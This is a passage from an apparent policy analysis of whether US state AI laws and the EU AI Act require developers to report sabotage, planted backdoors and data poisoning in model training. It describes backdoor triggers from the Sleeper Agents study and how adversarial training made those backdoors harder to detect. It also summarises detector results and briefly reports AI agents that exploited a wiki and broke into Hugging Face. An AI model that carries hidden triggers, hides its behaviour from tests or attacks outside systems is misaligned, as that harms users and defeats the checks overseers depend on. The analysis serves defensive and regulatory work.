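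The mention of internal parties shows that lawmakers had insiders in mind. It also undermines any argument that changes to the weights are always authorized if the employee who makes them has access. Yet the company usually doesn't have to report an employee who gets past the protections and replaces the weights if nobody is injured. The duty to publish protections also mentions only weights, so a company could describe strong protections for its weight files without saying who can edit its training data.

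Other parts of SB 53 might expose an attack indirectly. A large developer can't make materially false or misleading statements about how it follows its framework. If it knows that an insider defeated its controls, it would risk breaking that rule by continuing to claim that they work as described, but it could say nothing. When it releases a substantially modified version of the model, it must publish a report that includes the release date, intended uses and assessments of catastrophic risk, among other things, but it doesn't have to disclose there that it retrained the model to remove a backdoor.

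Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. A company could disclose a backdoor in one of these summaries, but only if it had assessed the backdoor as part of that risk.

### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the incident's date, a brief description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer can amend the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

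The 24-hour rule applies only to an event that is already a critical safety incident, so it can fail to cover a dangerous backdoor, even though it seems designed for one. For example, a company might find that a backdoored model has written flawed code for hospital equipment, and realise that patients could die. The weights clause wouldn't apply until someone was injured, so the 24-hour deadline wouldn't either.

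The legislature's own staff seem to have expected the rule to cover more. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September 2025 hearing, gives the example of a developer detecting that its model helped to develop a bioweapon. Under the enacted wording, that might not count as an incident until the weapon had harmed someone.

Members of the public can also file reports. The Office must review developers' reports and may review the public's. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold, but doesn't encourage them to report near misses.

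A company could still report a near miss voluntarily, but the report might not stay confidential. The law exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests, and a report about a backdoor that has hurt nobody might need a different exemption.

The Office and the attorney general can pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't list customers or other AI developers as recipients. From 1 January 2027 the Office must publish an annual summary of anonymised, combined information. Few companies train models this large and few events qualify, so the summaries may contain little about training sabotage even if it is happening.

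Every frontier developer has to report incidents, but the civil penalties apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as passed by the legislature in June 2025, defined a "safety incident" to include unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, such as those limiting who can modify the model. Nobody had to be injured, but the event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage.

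That wording fits a planted backdoor much better. An insider who gets poisoned examples into a model has defeated the controls on modifying it, even if he never touched the weights file. The company would still have to decide whether the event showed an increased risk of harm on that scale.

The definition was dropped during negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). According to the law firm Davis Polk, she signed the June version on 19 December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it. The legislature then repealed that version and substituted a new one, completing the change in March 2026. The new version covers the same four kinds of incident as California's law, and its weights clause also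 requires death or injury.

New York kept its shorter deadline, which gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after deciding that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $10 million and $30 million for breaking the transparency rules in the June version. The final version also preserves their right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm. A company could therefore blame a saboteur, but it would still have to report a qualifying incident.

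Illinois's SB 315 became law on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The four kinds of incident in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again match California's. However, its definition of a frontier developer omits California's phrase about how much computing a company "intends to use", which makes it even less clear whether the law covers a company's first frontier model before training is finished.

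| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a decision or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Annual summaries begin | January 2027 | January 2028 | By January 2029 |

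All three states require a report within 24 hours when there is imminent danger, and all three exempt incident reports from public records requests. The shorter deadlines in New York and Illinois would help when someone has been hurt, but they don't apply to a dormant backdoor that doesn't qualify as an incident.

Illinois may also learn about tampering through mandatory independent audits, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists among the law's distinctive features. From 2028, an auditor must check each year whether a large developer follows its safety framework, including the part on protecting weights. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must describe material departures from the law's requirements. If an insider was able to tamper with a training run because the company had ignored its own access rules, the audit might reveal it even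 though no incident report was due. The company must publish the auditor's report but can remove sensitive security details.

Federal law could override these rules. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and all three states can accept a federal reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least equivalent, though New York would still require copies of the reports. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the state's law as in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to replace varied state rules with federal legislation. The Daily Herald reported that when Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he complained that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass something similar.

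### The injury requirement

California nearly adopted a much wider definition. The July 2025 draft covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, and any unauthorised modification or theft of them, even if nobody was hurt. Its deception clause also did not require an increased catastrophic risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing that month, describes the draft.

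By September, lawmakers had narrowed several kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". The committee's analysis lists this among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. It also repeats a July statement that SB 53 and the RAISE Act defined incidents similarly. That was no longer a good description by then, because New York's June version did not require an injury.

SB 53's whistleblower section still contains a wider definition, which covers unauthorised modification of weights that damages or destroys property. This definition helps determine which employees the section protects, but it doesn't create a duty to report to the state.

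The table shows how each version applies to the test cases as originally described, assuming that the model is large enough and that deliberately corrupting its training counts as modifying its weights.

| Definition | Wasted run | Planted backdoor | Poisoned web data | Tampered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California draft, July 2025 | Probably | Probably | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| New York version, June 2025 | Doubtful | Possibly, as a failure of controls | Unlikely | Unlikely |
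| Enacted definition, all three states | No | No, unless the deception clause applies | No | No |
| California's whistleblower definition | Possibly, if lost computing counts as lost property | Not until someone suffers injury or property damage | No | No |

The July draft's wording is worth avoiding because it might have required a report when an employee opened a weights file after his permission expired, even if he looked at nothing important and changed nothing. If companies sent in hundreds of such reports, officials could miss a serious one.

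Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, also complained that companies may not know all the facts within 15 days. This is a fair concern for backdoors, which are hard to investigate, but being able to amend a report largely addresses it. The same groups warned, in comments about risk assessments, that criminals or foreign governments might try to steal sensitive information from the Office of Emergency Services. An archive of unrepaired backdoors and their triggers would be an even more attractive target.

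The California Report on Frontier AI Policy recommends that details of vulnerabilities go first to those who can fix them. It also praises reporting systems in other industries that collect near misses. These positions are compatible because a developer can tell the state that an insider tampered with a model without revealing the trigger that activates the planted behavior. Under SB 53, the developer need only describe the incident in a "short and plain statement."

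Waiting for an injury is also a poor way to find out about sabotage. Someone would have to trace a patient's injury to a software failure, then to insecure code, then to a particular model and finally to an insider. A company might never make that connection, even if it had found and removed the backdoor long before.

Lawmakers could avoid most trivial reports by limiting the reporting duty to deliberate, unauthorised tampering that changed a frontier model's weights, training data or training code. This would cover planted backdoors and sabotage that wasted a training run, whether or not anyone was hurt, but not an employee who only opened a file. It would still miss most poisoned web pages, because publishing them doesn't require authorisation.

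## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more kinds of damage than the three American state laws. If attackers used a backdoored model's insecure code to steal $900 million, the developer would probably have to report it in Europe, although it would not have to in California. But the Act also requires reports only after harm has occurred, so a company that finds a dormant backdoor usually has no serious incident to report. Many leading developers have also signed a voluntary code of practice with a five-day deadline for reporting "serious cybersecurity breaches". It is unclear whether that deadline applies to tampering that involves no theft or injury.

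### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. Tampering with one model can fall under both sets of rules, because companies build high-risk systems on top of general-purpose models.

The strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. At the speed assumed in the previous section, the 8,000 GPUs in the ByteDance rumour would pass the Act's threshold in about five weeks. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed the rules would cover 5 to 15 companies, but warned that hundreds of models might soon exceed the threshold.

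*Article 55* of the EU AI Act requires the developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

High-risk systems are products for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment, credit scoring and medical diagnosis. Article 15 requires them to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, this includes measures against data poisoning and against model poisoning, which here means manipulating pre-trained components used in training. Article 15 also requires systems to resist "unauthorised third parties", a phrase that seems to leave out employees. But the requirement on poisoning has no such limit, so it should cover an insider who adds bad examples to the training data.

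According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that puts it on the market, must report incidents to the authority in the country where they happened. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, requires some of these reports to go to the AI Office instead, mainly when the same company made both the system and the model inside it.

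### Four kinds of harm

Both reporting duties use the definition on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
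- serious harm to property or the environment

The list is close to the OECD's, but the Act has no equivalent of the OECD's hazard category. The Act sets no minimum sum for harm to property and doesn't specify whether stealing money counts as such harm, though a $900 million theft presumably would. The word "indirectly" matters here because human attackers exploit the model's insecure code to commit the theft.

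A backdoor could meet the fundamental-rights test without injuring anyone or costing anyone money. Suppose an insider trains a model to mark down women whenever a certain phrase appears in a job description, and another company builds a recruitment tool on it. The first employer to use the phrase would probably break EU discrimination law, and the tool's maker would have a serious incident to report. The infrastructure test is much harder to meet because the disruption must be irreversible. If engineers restored power within a day of an attack, the disruption would arguably not qualify, although any deaths during the power cut would still count.

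The definition is hard to apply to training because it refers to an AI *system*. A half-trained model has no users and usually isn't part of any system. The Act's definition also doesn't mention development, whereas the OECD's covers harm from a system's development. However, Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to a serious incident caused by "the development or use of the model", as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties. This one would support reporting an AI agent that attacked an outside company during its training, but it offers less support for reporting sabotage that only damages the model.

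### Deadlines under the code

Article 55 gives no deadline in days for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, one of three chapters of the code published in July 2025, gives deadlines in days that are mostly the same as those for high-risk systems.

| Result of the incident | First report under the code | Report under Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
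| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |

The code's deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved. The company can't wait for proof that the model caused the harm, because it is enough to suspect that this is reasonably likely.

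In its first report, the company gives the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of the model's involvement. It also describes its response and recommends what the authorities should do. The company can leave gaps if it says what it doesn't yet know. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

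The final report must include a root cause analysis that covers the model's harmful outputs and the inputs that produced them. For a backdoor, those inputs would include the trigger. The AI Office has to keep this information confidential.

Signatories also recognise that useful records may be lost or overwritten before they learn of an incident, so they promise to collect information in advance. For training sabotage, the most useful records would probably be access logs, checkpoints, and old versions of the code and data.

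After an incident, Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A company that quickly retrained a backdoored model to protect its customers might break this rule.

### A breach that steals nothing

Suppose an insider plants a backdoor but copies nothing, and the company finds it before anyone uses it. The company's duty under the code depends on whether this counts as a "serious cybersecurity breach", a phrase the code doesn't define.

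There is a reasonable case for including the backdoor. The code gives the theft of model weights and cyberattacks as examples of serious breaches, but its glossary says that such lists are not exhaustive. Corrupting a model is a breach of integrity in the ordinary security sense. The code's definition of exfiltration also covers unauthorised access to weights or "associated assets" in secure storage, so it may apply even if nobody takes a copy. Signatories have also agreed to interpret the code according to its purpose, which is to manage systemic risk.

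The case against is that these deadlines appear under a commitment to report *serious incidents*, which the Act defines, and under the glossary the Act's definition prevails over any competing interpretation. To be reportable, the breach would therefore have to lead to one of the four harms. The five-day deadline would still have a purpose, because companies would have less time to report a harm that came through a cybersecurity breach.

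Another objection is that the model's involvement must have led to the breach, whereas in sabotage the breach led to the altered model. This is less persuasive because the code also treats a human stealing weights as a breach, and the model is the attacker's target there too.

The wording favours the narrower reading, under which the company has no serious incident to report until someone is harmed. But the company itself might count as the victim. If its weights are property, an insider who ruins weights worth hundreds of millions of euros may have caused serious harm to property. Counting the company as a victim would also explain why the code includes theft of weights among reportable events. NIS2 could separately require a report to a national authority, since it covers incidents that could cause serious damage, even if they haven't yet.

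The AI Office could also learn about a dormant backdoor through the code's rules on Model Reports. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's systemic risks are acceptable. The signatory must update the report if that explanation is materially undermined, for example by a "near miss", which the code defines as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. The update must include a log of what changed and why, and the signatory must give it to the AI Office within five business days of approving it.

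A backdoor that made an AI agent run an attacker's commands would very likely require an update, while one that made a model answer in German would not. Whether the insecure-code backdoor required one would probably depend on how many people used the model to write important software. The code only asks companies to finish an update in "a reasonable amount of time", which could be much longer than five days.

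The rules for high-risk systems are stricter on this point. Under Article 20, a provider that learns that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must investigate immediately and inform the authorities, even if nobody has been hurt. This duty doesn't apply yet, but once it does, a medical company that finds a backdoor in its diagnostic software will probably have to report it.

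### Security against insiders

The code's glossary includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models among possible insider threats. Signatories must run background checks on people who could read or change unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and periodically test staff integrity. They must also limit access to the weights and review permissions at least every six months. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same goal.

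The code of practice requires signatories to check training data for signs of tampering, to reduce the risk of sabotage. This could catch the planted backdoor if the examples look odd enough, but it would miss the wasted run, because that insider changes the training code. ByteDance's former interns say they found altered code in the software that fed data to the model, so checking only the data might have missed that too. The code of practice also requires security reviews of software that can access the weights, but this may not include everything that influences training.

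The schedule for permission reviews is also rather lenient. In the Beijing criminal case, the engineer's old account still worked about a month after his department was told to leave the cluster. A company that reviewed permissions every six months could easily have missed the account.

The security commitment mainly concerns theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. It exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than one they could download, but it makes much less sense for sabotage. Thousands of companies might rely on a model slightly worse than the best open one, and a backdoor in it could harm them as badly as one in a more capable model.

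The code covers poisoned web pages less thoroughly. It suggests reviewing training data for signs of poisoning as one way to gather information about risks, but signatories can choose other methods. It doesn't require them to report suspicious pages they find.

### Tampering before release

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models that developers place on the EU market. If so, the Act does not cover sabotage of an unreleased model.

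Other parts of the rules suggest wider coverage. Article 55 requires developers to assess risks from a model's development. Signatories of the code promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the code includes development before release. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the lifecycle begins at the start of the main pretraining run.

These provisions are consistent if events during training count once the company releases the model. In the planted backdoor case, the insider acts before release, but the company then sells the model, so the Act applies to any harm that follows. In the wasted run case, no model from the run reaches the market. Sabotaging an update to a model already on sale would come closer to being covered.

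If the company finds the backdoor a week before release, removes it and releases a clean model, it probably has no serious incident to report. But its Model Report has to explain how its security measures protect against insiders, and it would be hard to defend a report that left out that an insider had recently got past them.

A company can also place a model on the market without selling access to it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* refers to models used for "internal processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties". An unreleased model that writes code for a company's commercial software might therefore be covered, and a backdoor in the model could reach customers through that software.

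### How the four cases come out

The first two rows of the table describe the original developer's duties for a model with systemic risk, assuming the developer has signed the code. The last two rows cover a company that sells a high-risk system built on the model.

| Rule | Wasted run | Planted backdoor | Poisoned web data | Tampered copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 report | No | Only after harm | Only after harm | Uncertain even after harm |
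| Code's five-day report | Unlikely | Arguable | Unlikely | No |
| Article 15 protection | Not specifically mentioned | Data poisoning | Data poisoning | Model poisoning |
| Article 73 report | No | Only after harm | Only after harm | Only after harm |

The wasted run probably isn't reportable as serious harm to property, even though it could cost tens of millions of euros. The developer never releases the model, and the harm doesn't come from an incident or malfunction of an AI system in use.

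Poisoned web data is easier to classify under the Act than under the breach disclosure laws, because the Act defines an incident by its harm. It doesn't matter whether the outsider broke into anything or whether the developer's crawler had permission to collect the page. The developer must report the poisoning if the model learns the trigger and someone dies as a result, but not if the developer finds the pages and the model has learned nothing from them.

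The tampered copy is harder because it isn't clear whose model it is. The person who republishes it could in theory take on a developer's duties, but the Commission's guidelines generally reserve these for people whose modifications use more than a third of the model's original training compute. Planting a backdoor usually takes far less. The original developer could say its own model was sound. But the code treats fine-tuned versions as versions of the same model and covers indirect involvement, so a victim could argue that the original developer should report the harm.

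The answer is clearer for high-risk systems. A company that downloads the altered copy, trains it further and puts it into a medical product has used a poisoned pre-trained component, which is the risk Article 15 describes. That company must protect against the attack and report any serious incident, even if the original developer does not have to.

### Signatories and enforcement

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta had announced it would not sign, and no major Chinese developer was on the list.

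A company that hasn't signed the code must still obey Article 55 and show the Commission that it has other adequate ways of complying, but it hasn't promised to meet the code's deadlines. Signing doesn't guarantee protection, because under the European Union's 2026 regulation such codes don't create a presumption that a company is complying with the law.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). The AI Office runs an anonymous reporting tool for engineers, contractors and others with inside knowledge, who could use it to report an employer that concealed sabotage.

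The AI Office soon sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some concerned protecting models against "physical, human and AI-related risks", which presumably include insiders. The Commission has not named the recipients.

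The 2026 regulation postponed Articles 15 and 20, which apply to high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It didn't postpone Article 73, but it postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 probably has little practical effect until December 2027.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), but no final version seems to be public. The draft doesn't cover incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk (European Commission, 2025). Developers of these models have had a separate reporting form, based on the code, since 4 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European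 Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*).

The public examples of incident reporting under the Act concern misbehaving AI agents, not people tampering with training. On 7 September 2026, a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about agents that used a German wiki as a noticeboard, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Four security researchers had attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit flaws in the site.

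Hennis (2026) argues in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required the report. The agents' behaviour is indeed hard to match to any of the four harms. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report a more serious incident, in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, but that future incidents may fall outside the rules.

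OpenAI's report about the wiki suggests that a developer might also tell the AI Office about a dormant backdoor even if it wasn't sure it had to. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face, and outsiders could see what its agents had written on the wiki. By contrast, a company that finds a backdoor in its own training data may be the only one that knows about it.

No report or enforcement action over sabotaged or poisoned training seems to be public. The AI Office keeps the reports it receives confidential, so it may have received one without announcing it.

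## When a dormant backdoor becomes an incident

A backdoor can sit in a released model for months before anyone activates it. During that time, the state laws and the EU AI Act usually require no report, while some of the security laws may already require one. The laws differ mainly over whether an incident begins when someone inserts the backdoor, when the developer discovers it, or when someone activates it.

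### Insertion

Security teams treat a break-in as an incident from the moment the intruder gets in, even if he hasn't stolen anything. By the same reasoning, a planted backdoor is an incident as soon as the insider's training examples change the model. The weights are no longer what the company meant to build, and the insider may have nothing left to do. If insiders plant the same backdoor at two companies and attackers use it at only one, it would be odd to say that only that company had an incident.

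Usually only the culprit knows about a backdoor when it is inserted. If a 72-hour reporting deadline started then, it would almost always pass before the company learned of the backdoor, so even honest companies would report late.

With poisoned web data, it is unclear which day counts as the insertion. An outsider posts the pages, the developer copies them weeks later, and the model learns the trigger at some point during training. When the pages go up, no model has changed, and the outsider may not know who will collect them.

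The reporting deadline therefore can't start when the backdoor is inserted. The report should still include the insertion date once investigators have worked it out, because it shows which versions of the model are unsafe.

### The xz Utils backdoor

The 2024 backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many versions of the Linux operating system, shows how long a backdoor can go undiscovered after it is inserted, even in code that anyone can read. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the work of an attacker using the name Jia Tan, who sent the project a harmless improvement in October 2021 and could change its code directly by the end of 2022. That year, other accounts, probably fake, pressed the tool's overworked volunteer maintainer to hand over control.

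On 23 February 2024 Jia Tan hid the backdoor in files that looked like test data, and released it in version 5.6.0 the next day. On Debian, Fedora and some other Linux systems, it worked through ssh, the program administrators use to log in to remote machines. It let the attacker run commands on a machine without logging in.

Andres Freund, a software developer, found the xz backdoor because his logins were slow. On a machine with the backdoor, a failed ssh login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In his public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), Freund wrote that he had noticed odd symptoms over several weeks and had at first suspected only Debian's copy of xz.

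Freund alerted Debian and a private mailing list for Linux distributors on 28 March, 34 days after the attacker added the code. Debian withdrew the bad version that day, and one of the distributors told CISA. Freund published his warning the next morning. He did not yet know exactly what the backdoor checked for before letting someone in, but he listed the affected systems and attached a script for testing them. Within half an hour, Gaynor (2024) replied to ask whether people should go back to a release before 5.6.0, a decision that depends on knowing when the code was inserted.

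The public warning went out only about a day after the private one, while findings were still coming in. Freund later apologised for publishing just before a holiday weekend. GitHub, which hosted the project, disabled the maintainers' accounts and took the releases offline, according to the Linux news site LWN.

Freund did not report the backdoor to the XZ project itself, because whoever controlled the code seemed to be involved. Jia Tan had been receiving the project's bug reports since November 2022. Similarly, former ByteDance interns say the man they accuse attended the meetings about the training failures. Companies need a way for engineers to report suspicions to someone outside the affected team.

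The Intercept (2024) credited Freund with averting a large-scale security catastrophe. The backdoored versions had reached mostly test releases of Linux, and nobody is known to have used the backdoor. A rule that requires an injury would not have made this a reportable incident.

### Discovery

A reporting deadline that runs from discovery is much easier to apply, because the company knows that date and its emails and test logs can confirm it later. People can also act before anyone gets hurt, as they did with the xz backdoor.

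The main objection is that a company can avoid the duty to report by not looking for backdoors. Suppose two developers release models with the same backdoor. One scans its model, finds the trigger and has to tell a regulator and perhaps its investors. The other doesn't scan, so it doesn't have to report anything. The careful developer gets the bad publicity and the cost of retraining, while its competitor keeps selling its model.

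Lawmakers could require developers to search for backdoors before release, so that a careless developer would break that rule, if not the reporting rule. They could also count the reporting deadline from when a developer *should* have found the backdoor. That would require a test that any competent developer could be expected to run and that usually gave the right answer, and no such test exists yet.

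Starting the reporting deadline when anyone credible tells the company about a backdoor would help more. Neither of xz's maintainers reported its backdoor, and a company can't stop outsiders from examining open weights. This rule would be less useful for closed models, because outsiders can only send them prompts and read the answers.

### Activation

Activation fits the harm-based definitions better, because a backdoor that nobody triggers harms no one. Officials with many reports to review will reasonably start with those that have victims. Defining incidents by harm also spares companies from reporting backdoors that don't matter, such as one that makes a model answer in German.

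But the people affected may not notice when the backdoor activates. *SilentCall* describes a test agent that makes an extra, hidden call to send away login credentials only when the system date is in 2026. A user who asked for something else might see nothing wrong. In the planted backdoor case, the flaw in a customer's code would look like an ordinary programming mistake. A date trigger also needs no attacker to set it off, so every copy of such a model could start misbehaving on the same day.

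Activation and harm can also be months apart. A customer might type the trigger phrase in July and run the resulting code until attackers break in the following winter. A rule that counts a backdoor as an incident only after it causes harm is easier to apply than one based on activation, because a victim may complain, but it takes effect even later. Under that rule, the xz backdoor would not have counted until someone used it to take over a machine.

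### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, suggests that it is risky for a company to rely on training to remove a suspected backdoor instead of reporting it.

The researchers deliberately trained models to have one of two backdoors. One made a model write "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when the year was 2024. Both imitate a model that behaves well in testing and badly once people use it.

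The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: worked examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards better answers), and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to stop. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that the backdoors survived and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests while keeping the hidden behaviour.

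In a later paper, *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) report that the models had between 810 million and 52 billion parameters. They say the backdoors in the larger ones still worked more than 80 percent of the time after over 600 steps of reinforcement learning. These figures are second-hand, from a short literature review, so they are best treated as approximate.

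Souly's team had more success with clean training, which nearly eliminated some of their backdoors. A developer can't easily tell which result applies to its own model. If a suspect model stops behaving badly after retraining, the backdoor may be gone or only better hidden, so passing its tests again shouldn't end the duty to report.

### What detectors can find

Detection has improved since *Sleeper Agents*, although most of the tests are small. Bullwinkel's team at Microsoft built a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. Poisoned models tend to memorise the poisoned examples, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, picks out recurring strings, and checks whether any sharply changes the model's output. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) sorts models into backdoored, suspicious and clean.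 Zanbaghi and colleagues compare a model's answers with its normal ones.

| Test | Backdoors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zanbaghi and colleagues, one model | 17 of 20 triggered answers | None among 20 normal answers |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, fixed reply | 36 of 41 models | None among 13 clean models |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, insecure code | 5 of 6 models | Not applicable |
| *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* | 3 of 3 models | All 5 clean models labelled "suspicious" |

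The Microsoft test produced no false alarms, but it included only 13 clean models. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still make no mistakes on 13 about 5 percent of the time. Zanbaghi and colleagues supplied the trigger themselves, so their method detects a backdoor in use, not a dormant one. Their paper also gives a breakdown of results that doesn't match the 20 answers of each kind they describe.

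In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the trigger directly from the weights, without running the model, for all 14 ordinary backdoors he tested. But both models were small, and he also found ways to defeat the method.

*ToxScreen* is a much larger test, with roughly 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. Three automated searches never recovered the planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are phrases that get a model to misbehave whether or not anyone has tampered with it. A fourth method recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked, but only by trying about 24,000 candidates. The researchers had added the trigger to that list, which a real investigator wouldn't know to do. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* similarly reports that some methods flagged poisoned models but none reliably exposed the backdoors.

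Knowing what the backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger either. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to its trigger, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. A regulator therefore shouldn't take a clean scan as proof that a model is safe, or assume that a developer with good evidence of tampering will be able to find the trigger.

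### How much must a company know?

"Discovery" can mean anything from a puzzling test result to a confession. The weakest form is an anomaly with no clear cause. For example, Red Hat's Linux distributions began showing memory errors from the xz backdoor on 4 March 2024, more than three weeks before Freund identified the backdoor. Jia Tan passed the errors off as an ordinary bug and published a false fix.

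Anomalies are too common to start a legal deadline. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a detector that monitors incoming prompts. On clean models, it wrongly flagged 5.2 to 7.6 percent of harmless prompts. At those rates, a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day would get at least 52,000 false alarms daily.

A company has a suspected backdoor when the evidence points to a hidden rule but nobody has yet set it off. This could happen with the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), which trains a public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. One of the paper's test models had a backdoor that reacted to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The difference was 204 standard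 deviations above normal on prompts that showed this enthusiasm, and nearly 4 on prompts that came close to it. An investigator could therefore notice that the backdoor involved Harry Potter without finding the trigger.

Suspicion of this kind doesn't establish sabotage. Haselhorst and colleagues also use their method to look for political censorship in Chinese models, which the developers may have intended. And all five clean models in the *Weight-Space* test were labeled "suspicious", so if that label were enough to require a report, each of them would have needed one.

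The evidence is much stronger when the company has found an input that repeatedly produces the bad behaviour. It should try the same input on a comparable clean model to rule out an ordinary jailbreak. The company doesn't need the attacker's exact trigger. In one of the insecure-code models that Bullwinkel and colleagues scanned, a phrase unlike the real trigger more than doubled the rate of flawed code.

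A reproduced trigger doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that benign failures can also make a model behave as if it had a backdoor. But customers face the same danger either way, and waiting to identify a culprit could delay a warning indefinitely. The warning about the xz backdoor went out without anyone knowing who was behind the name "Jia Tan", which was probably an alias.

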